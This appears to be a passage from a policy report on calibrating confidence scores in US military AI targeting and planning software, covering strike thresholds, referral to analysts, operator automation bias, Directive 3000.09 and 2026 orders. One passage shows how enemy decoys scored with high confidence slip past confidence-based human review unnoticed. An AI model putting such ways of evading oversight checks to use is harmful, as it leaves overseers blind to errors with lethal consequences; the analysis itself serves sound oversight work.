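Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which bots predict future events. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of the site's own bots combined OpenAI's o3 model with a news search, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*. The autumn 2025 tournament included questions on geopolitics. Afterwards, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded from 39 developers' answers and the bots' records that, when everyone uses a leading model, the software around it makes a much larger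 difference. One bot's record therefore doesn't transfer to military software that uses the same language model with different instructions and sources. A bot's rank also doesn't show whether events it gave a 90 percent chance happened 90 percent of the time, especially for wars, which are a small part of the questions.

### Plans without probabilities

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software near Las Vegas in an experiment called DASH-2. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match aircraft and weapons to a given target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced about 400 times as many plans per minute as the staff.

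Some of the plans wouldn't have worked. Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that in one kind of error the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He blamed the short preparation time and expects later versions to include such factors. The public accounts don't give the share of unworkable plans, mention any confidence attached to the plans, or specify whether the tools used language models.

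Without a confidence for each plan, staff have to check all of them with equal care. At two minutes each, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. Even a rough ranking would help them start with the most promising plan, and a calibrated probability would also show when none of the ten was good enough. The probabilities would also have to allow for shared errors. If the software doesn't account for the clouds, all ten plans may fail together, so ten plans that each have a 0.9 chance of working would give far less security than they would if their failures were independent.

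Calibration would be unusually easy to measure here, because experienced planners can judge whether a plan is workable without waiting for a war. As with target detections, about 25 independent plans given a 0.9 probability of being workable would usually reveal an error of 20 percentage points, if the exercise spread them over different targets and kinds of weather. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, said the next one should help "illuminate risk". If the software gives that risk as a number, the Air Force could compare it with the planners' verdicts. A good result would show only that the software is calibrated on whether plans are workable on paper, because the test would not include an enemy's response.

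## Decision thresholds, testing and official requirements

A miscalibrated probability does harm when it leads someone to a different decision. Suppose a correct strike is worth B to a force and a wrong one costs C, measured in the same unit. If the target has a probability p of being military, a strike has an expected value of

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when p is above C/(B + C). If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, C is 9B and the threshold is 0.9. A force that strikes at a true probability of 0.9 breaks even on average, since 0.9B − 0.1 × 9B = 0. If the software reports 0.9 when the true probability is 0.25, as in Simpson's account of the Air Force missile test, each strike loses 6.5B on average.

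| Stated probability | True probability | Decision at a threshold of 0.9 | Average result | Result of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | strike | +0.5B | +0.5B |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | strike | −0.5B | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | strike | −6.5B | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | hold fire | 0 | +0.5B |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | hold fire | 0 | 0 |

Overconfidence of 10 points at 0.95 does more harm here than overconfidence of 20 points at 0.80, because the first causes strikes that shouldn't happen and the second doesn't change the decision to hold fire. Expected calibration error includes both, so a tester who knows the threshold should also report how large the errors are on each side of it.

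The weights are only illustrative. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Neither rule sets numerical weights for destroyed tanks and dead civilians, so no legal adviser could derive 0.9 from them.

C also depends on what is hit by mistake, which a single value doesn't show. If the only alternative to a tank is a decoy, C is just the wasted missile, say 0.1B, and the threshold is 0.09. If the alternative is an ambulance and C is 99B, the threshold is 0.99. A commander given a calibrated probability of 0.95 for "tank" therefore still needs to know how the remaining 0.05 is divided among the alternatives.

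Holding fire can also cause harm. If a real missile launcher is spared and then fires, causing harm L, the threshold becomes C/(B + C + L). When C is 9B and L is 5B, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

### Lower thresholds and untested ranges

A commander who runs out of targets scored above 0.9 can get more by lowering the threshold to 0.7. Suppose 100 detections score above 0.9, with an average confidence of 0.95, and testers have found these scores calibrated, so about five are wrong. Another 300 detections score between 0.7 and 0.9, with an average of 0.8. If these scores are calibrated too, the lower threshold adds about 60 wrong targets. If only half of the 300 are military, it adds 150.

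The force can't tell which is the case from its own strike records, because it has only attacked detections above 0.9. It needs a new, larger random sample, because the test that needed about 250 verified outcomes to find a 5-point error at 0.9 needs about 530 at 0.7.

Lowering the threshold also changes the implied weight of a wrong strike relative to a correct one. A threshold of 0.7 is right if a wrong strike is about 2.3 times as bad as a correct one is good. If nothing else about the war has changed, the commander has in effect decided that hitting the wrong target matters about a quarter as much as before. A real emergency, such as the launcher about to fire, can justify the lower threshold, but it doesn't make the software any better tested at 0.7.

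### Referring doubtful cases to a person

*Abstention* means that software withholds an answer when its confidence is low, and *referral* means that it passes the case to a person. Suppose an analyst's check always gives the right answer, and let R be the loss from the time and delay it involves. Referral then has an expected value of pB − R. It is better than an automatic strike when (1 − p)C is more than R, and better than dropping the case when pB is more than R. With C at 9B and R at 0.45B, the force should refer every case with p between 0.45 and 0.95.

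In *Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2023 article in a US Air Force journal, Maj. Ayla Reed gives a threshold rule for identifying objects in space from infrared data. Above 95 percent certainty, the software updates the official catalogue by itself. Between 75 and 95 percent, it either looks for intercepted signals that match with more than 75 percent certainty or sends the case to a person.

Both abstention and referral rely on the software's confidence falling when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the software makes 1,000 detections a week and refers 200 of them to an analyst. The enemy then puts out 300 decoys, which the software scores at 0.97. None of the decoys is referred, so the share of detections referred falls from 20 to 15 percent. The software has become much less accurate, but anyone monitoring that share would think it had become more confident.

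At a 2022 workshop for the US Army, Azad Madni, an engineer at the University of Southern California, advised using AI in ordinary situations and having people help it in novel ones. The National Academies summarised the workshop in *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). The advice is sensible, but it depends on a person or system recognising that a situation is novel, and the enemy designs decoys to look ordinary.

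A force can avoid some of this by basing referral on facts other than confidence. It could send every detection to an analyst during the first weeks in a new theatre, after a change of sensor, or when the location is near a school. Random audits would catch some of what these rules miss.

### Operators who accept what the machine finds

Referral also assumes that the person reviews the case properly. Kraus repeats an account from Manson's book in which an officer describes agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This one officer's account doesn't show how many detections the officer rejected or whether the accepted ones were right. If nearly all of the accepted ones were right, accepting them quickly was reasonable.

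To judge how well human review works, a force would need to know how often operators accept correct detections and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose the software presents 100 detections, of which 60 are military. An attentive reviewer rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones and three of the correct ones, which leaves 67 targets, 85 percent of them military. A reviewer who accepts almost everything is also "a human in the loop", but rejects only four wrong ones and one correct one, which leaves 95 targets, 62 percent of them military. A force could measure the two rates in exercises by mixing in detections it already knows to be wrong.

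Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech told the Army workshop that people often find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to approve or veto a machine's suggestion. She argued that judging is only one stage of a longer process of noticing and understanding, so people who see only the final suggestion tend to judge it badly. In an experiment, her team gave people a better view of the information behind the AI's suggestions without changing the AI. The participants performed better, trusted the AI less and were better at telling when it was mistaken. This suggests that a targeting screen should show the age and source of the data as well as a box with a number.

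Support for showing operators a model's uncertainty is mixed. Reed cites one study in which it helped teams of people and unmanned vehicles perform better. She also cites a warning from the research organisation MITRE that controls people don't understand can increase their bias towards the machine, or let them pick the setting that gives the answer they want. Operators may also interpret the same estimate of 0.8 differently, even if it is well calibrated.

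Time pressure makes careful review harder, perhaps more because of the number of candidate targets than the number of strikes. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), or about 340 a day. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, which eight people could do. If analysts had to sort through 20 detections to find each target, spending ten minutes on each detection would take more than 1,100 hours a day, so software that produces many false detections leaves analysts less time to catch its errors.

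In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It never mentions calibration. The word "confidence" appears several times, but it refers to the department's assurance that a weapon will work, not to a number that software attaches to a target.

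Several of its requirements come close, however:

- Testing must give sufficient confidence that weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".
- A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must stop or ask its operator. This is a referral rule, but nothing in it ties the referral to low confidence in the target's identity.
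- Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use.
- After initial operational testing, developers must show that later changes haven't degraded "critical safety features". The Pentagon could count calibrated confidence as one of these, and would then have to check it after every retraining.

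The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A variant needs a new review if its intended environment, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those for the system already approved. A move from desert to jungle could require a new review, as could the enemy's use of decoys. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and officials could repeat the review using only accuracy figures.

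Many systems never go through this review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt even if software found and ranked those targets. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles are also exempt. The exempt weapons still need testing, and their owners must watch for changes in the environment that require more testing. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. Federal law requires notification of such waivers, and AGORA reproduces the requirement in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

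The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system, so the same classifier could be covered inside a missile but not on an analyst's screen. People disagree about whether Maven counts as a weapon. According to Kraus, Gen. Chris Donahue, who expanded its use for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it is a weapons system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven process of finding and attacking targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon has made Maven a program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget but doesn't settle whether it is a weapon.

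Outsiders can't find out whether any review has covered calibration. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Defense Department spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

### Who would have to measure it

The Department of Defense directive divides testing among offices. The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on testing AI in weapons and helps develop common test tools. The research and engineering office oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The operational test office sets standards for realistic tests and for the data that programmes collect after fielding.

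These duties are enough to support calibration checks. Guidance could require a reliability diagram for each sensor and region, and the data standard could require programmes to store the confidence of every detection and any verified outcome. Keeping these records takes staff, however, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office's staff in 2025.

GAO, Congress's audit office, recently surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which call for real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously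 after deployment. The division that helps teach these principles was authorized to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without such monitoring, nobody would notice if a model lost calibration in a new theatre.

### Orders issued in 2026

In January 2026, a Pentagon memo set the goal of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. The 2023 text was the latest version when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March, and no later one appears to be public. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the update the pivotal near-term step and suggested that it might relax the requirements for human judgement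 in some lower-risk systems.

NSPM-11 doesn't mention calibration. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. A developer could show that a system meets both definitions using accuracy figures alone. But the memorandum also gives officials 120 days to write standard methods for testing national-security AI, and they could include calibration. They may classify the methods, so the public might not learn whether calibration is included.

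Orders for particular weapons put more weight on speed. In late September, Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should treat delay as a risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use one another's test results to speed up approvals. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

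Whether a new theatre counts as a material change matters a great deal for calibration. Suppose a detector gives a radar track a 0.9 chance of being a drone, and testers confirmed this at a desert base where half the tracks were drones. On a coast where gulls make up 95 percent of the tracks, the base-rate correction would lower that score to 0.32, as it did for vehicles on the quiet road. Because the system and its use are the same, an approving official who doesn't know about base rates might see no reason for a new review.

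Hegseth's memo on Project Agincourt, signed two days later, starts planning for a separate command for autonomous warfare. It calls for an acquisition process with rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would put a similar command in charge of its own operational tests. Testers close to the users may learn sooner that conditions in a theatre have changed, but they would also answer to commanders who want the weapon in service.

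Faster software delivery could make calibration easier to track. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September 2026 instruction that connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and release software. These systems could compute a reliability diagram for every retrained model with almost no extra work, but they would still need verified cases from the current theatre.

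### Reed's standard for uncertainty

Reed proposes that the Pentagon require every piece of data in its digital systems to carry a tag stating its uncertainty. Even a device that reads fault codes on an F-16 would attach one, because a model might later use the reading to forecast repairs. Software would combine the tags into an uncertainty for the final result, and commanders could set a minimum certainty for each kind of action.

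For measured quantities, engineers know how to do the combining. If a result y depends on inputs x₁ to xₙ with independent errors u₁ to uₙ, then approximately

u(y)² = (∂y/∂x₁)²u₁² + … + (∂y/∂xₙ)²uₙ².

If a drone's position contributes 3 metres of uncertainty to a target's location and the direction of its camera contributes 4, the total uncertainty is 5 metres when the errors are independent, and 7 when they have the same cause and push the same way. Uncertainty about whether the target is a tank can't be expressed in metres, so the tag would have to hold the classifier's confidence.

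A tag shows that confidence but doesn't make it accurate. If a classifier assigns 0.95 confidence to its classifications and is right 60 percent of the time, the standard would pass the 0.95 unchanged to every system that uses it. Reed recognises that calibrated estimates take more resources to produce as problems get more complex. It would help if the tag also recorded where and when someone last checked the number against verified outcomes, and how many outcomes the check used. Commanders could then set a rule to disregard any confidence that nobody had checked in the current theatre.

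Reed also concedes that many of the uncertainties aren't available today, because measuring them is costly and there are many ways to estimate them. She accepts too that in a very complex system, the combined uncertainty may grow too large to be useful. If a conclusion requires ten independent inputs to all be right, and each has a 0.95 probability of being right, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.60. She answers that operators could still see which input contributes most of the uncertainty. She also suggests that wartime operators might do better with the intelligence agencies' standard phrases for probability than with the figures a data scientist would want.

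### DARPA's estimator and a tiered review

DARPA's Enabling Confidence programme aims to improve the estimates themselves. In the example Jacobs presented, one network estimates a target's distance and speed from radar data, and a second component estimates how uncertain those estimates are. A statistical stage then uses both to build target tracks. The developers compare the estimated uncertainty with ground truth, which is effectively a calibration check. The slides contain no numerical results and no mention of a change of theatre.

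The programme is aimed at combining several sensors, where a wrong uncertainty is particularly damaging. Suppose a radar puts a target at 10.0 kilometres, give or take 0.1, and a second sensor puts it at 10.4, give or take 0.2. The usual method weights each reading by one over its squared uncertainty and gets 10.08. If the radar's real uncertainty in this theatre is 0.4, the best estimate is 10.32, so understating the radar's uncertainty has moved the combined estimate 240 metres towards the radar's reading.

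At the Army workshop, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, said AI is hard to test efficiently because it has little history to draw on. Testers of a new radar know where to look for trouble because they have 80 years of gradual changes and operating experience behind them. She wanted the Pentagon to store and share test results and data from deployed systems across programmes. A developer could then see, for example, whether the last three classifiers sent to a snowy region had all become overconfident.

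Frase also proposed a tiered review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices, in which riskier products get closer scrutiny and monitoring continues after approval. If calibration were reviewed this way, software that sorts old imagery might need one test, while software that proposes targets would need a new one in each theatre.

At the workshop, the computer scientist Aaron Roth presented prediction sets that hold their coverage within overlapping groups and are often smaller. Aaron Luttman of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory asked whether the smaller sets made a real difference in practice. Roth replied that in some real cases they led to different decisions. Whether uncertainty estimates change decisions is also the right test for a military force.

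### Speed and human error rates

Many officers would put speed first. Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, credited AI with reducing work from hours or days to seconds. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley said that with AI, threat intelligence reaches a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. The Washington Institute reports both claims, which are the commanders' own and not independent measurements.

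Conley's example is strong because a false warning may only force a crew to take a detour, while a missed one may lead to the loss of an aircraft. If C is 1 for the detour and L is 99 for the lost aircraft, the threshold for passing on a warning is about 0.01, and a warning that arrives 20 minutes late may be useless. Calibration to within a few percentage points hardly matters for such warnings, but it matters much more when deciding whether to strike a vehicle that might be an ambulance.

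The comparison with people is harder to dismiss, because analysts and pilots also make mistakes and nobody asks them for a reliability diagram. Kraus recounts that a member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another said that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, in which Maven played no part, would have lived if its software had reached military drones sooner.

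Taken literally, the claim about machines is false, since Maven's models did worse than analysts in the best-known comparison. The claim is more plausible for friendly fire, because a force can take as many photographs of its own vehicles as it needs, from every angle. The Pentagon could test the Kabul claim by running the software on video of the strike. A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven objected that people who say it will save lives don't really specify how. Kraus replies that software could spot civilians whom people miss, but adds that faster targeting may also lead to more strikes.

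Suppose analysts find 100 targets a day and are wrong about 10 percent of them, while software finds 1,000 and is wrong about 5 percent. The software's error rate is half the analysts', but it leads to 50 wrong strikes a day instead of 10. If C is 9B, the analysts break even and the software gains 500B a day, provided the extra targets are worth as much as the first 100. If the software's error rate rises to 15 percent in a new theatre, it loses 500B a day. The total gain or loss is the average result per strike times the number of strikes, so a faster force has more reason to know its current error rate.

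A force doesn't always need calibrated scores. If it uses one fixed threshold, it only needs to know what share of the detections above that threshold are correct in the current theatre and month. It can compare that share with its analysts' record on the same images and choose the better of the two. A full reliability diagram adds little to this choice, as advocates of speed rightly argue. The diagram becomes necessary when the commander lowers the threshold, when software combines the score with other evidence, or when the decision concerns a single vehicle next to a hospital and the average over all detections is no longer enough.
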